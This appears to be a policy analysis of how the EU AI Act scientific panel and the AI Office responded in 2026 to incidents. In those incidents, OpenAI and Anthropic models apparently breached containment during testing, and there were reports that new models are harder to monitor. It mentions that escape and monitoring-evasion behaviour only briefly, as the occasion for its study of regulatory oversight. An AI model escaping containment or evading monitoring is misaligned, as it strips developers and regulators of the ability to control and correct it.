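The AI Office took the first formal step. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August. The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The requests came within four weeks of 2 August, and nothing connects them to the panel.

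The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It is unclear whether the members or the officials called it. The meeting covered the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what new models are doing, and recursive self-improvement. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen announced the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate for rogue agents.

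Members then suggested questions for the Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies about every case where a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their safety and security practices. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risks. Monitoring had been on the agenda on 9 October, so the panel may well have suggested that question.

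The notice lag was 80 days, counted from OpenAI's confirmation on 21 July to the EU panel's special meeting. The UN panel had published its whole brief on the attack 18 days before that meeting. The 80-day figure could be a little too high, because members may have discussed the incidents at the EU panel's first regular meeting, if that came earlier. The advice lag was much shorter. News reports date the Office's requests to October, so members took at most 22 days to supply their questions. There was no uptake lag, because the Office put the questions straight into its requests. Questions are among the easiest forms of advice to use, since an official can copy them into a letter without first deciding whether the panel is right.

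The panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first in person. The Office described its enforcement work and the areas where it needed scientific help, and invited members to propose topics of their own. In the afternoon members discussed the scope of their first projects, on five subjects:

- methods for evaluating models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and wider social risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
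- loss of control

Almost six months after their appointment, the members were still deciding what to work on. The autumn is a poor test of whether they can change priorities, because they had no programme to drop. Interrupting five projects in 2027, with rapporteurs already at work on each, will be harder than holding a special meeting was when no projects were under way.

### No alert by early December

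The panel does not appear to have issued any qualified alert. The Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, and its report on the November meeting mention the special meeting but no alert. The rules on publication don't cover alerts specifically, so the panel could have issued one confidentially. But the Commission mentions only questions from the panel, and it would have had little reason to hide a warning about incidents that both companies had already disclosed.

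An alert would also have achieved little. Alerts mainly make the Office decide within two weeks whether to use its powers, and by 9 October it had been using them for about six weeks. The members probably did more good by improving the Office's questions than they could have by voting on a warning about something everyone knew.

By 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's confirmation, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. The panel's advice accounts for at most 22 of those days. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

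The law may be a bigger obstacle than speed. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers therefore thought the Act did not cover the testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the question as open. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, even a unanimous alert from the panel would not help, because it can't give the Office a power that the Act withholds. The panel also can't do much about this gap, because the tasks in its call concern enforcing the Act, not changing it.

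### An office that can act alone

On paper, the EU's panel has the fastest design of these bodies. Members can start work at any time, a majority can adopt a warning, and the government has two weeks to decide on it. The AI Council could expect a reply within about three months, and the US President has a year to respond to a presidential committee. The UN panel can publish at any time, but no government has to reply. The two-week limit is useful despite its loopholes, because an official who wants to delay must keep finding new questions to ask.

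The objection is that the panel advises an office that could act without it, and the record so far supports this. The Office sent its first requests about six weeks before the special meeting, without an alert from the panel. It can also learn of serious incidents directly, because the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report them. On this view, the two-week limit speeds up a step that the Office no longer needs.

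But the Office is small for its job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people just before its new powers took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) both noted that by October critics were complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement. According to Uuk, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers then wrote to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to be able to check companies' claims for itself, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare.

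The Commission may appoint panel members to test models on its behalf, which helps because few regulators could hire 60 such specialists at public salaries. But each member has another job, and the national authorities that enforce other parts of the Act can also ask for the panel's help. The members' lack of time will therefore probably limit the panel's work sooner than any lack of legal powers.

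An alert would matter most when the Office didn't know about a risk or didn't want to act on it. Open-weight models, for example, could pose risks the Office didn't know about. Panel members could download a model like GLM-5.2, find a dangerous ability by testing it in their own laboratories, and send an alert without asking the company for anything. The Office would hear of it within weeks, though by then anyone else could also have downloaded the model.

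The Commission might also be reluctant to act. The US government opposes international rules on AI, most of the leading companies are American, and the Commission has to negotiate with Washington on many other issues. An independent warning would make it harder for the Commission to do nothing, but mostly if the public knew about it. When Rochelle Walensky overruled ACIP in 2021, the vote was public. The EU's AI Office could close an alert without giving the panel its reasons, and outsiders might never learn that the panel had sent one. The Commission could easily fix this by publishing the date and result of every alert, without the confidential details.

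### The end of the first term

All 60 terms end around 1 June 2028, because a replacement serves only the rest of the original term. The reserve list expires at the same time, when the Commission would need it most. Renewals could avoid a gap, and under the call members stay in office until their term ends "or until replaced", which may allow a short extension. But if the Commission wants many new members and again needs 350 days from the call to the appointments, it will have to open the next call by mid-June 2027, when the current members will have served only about a year.
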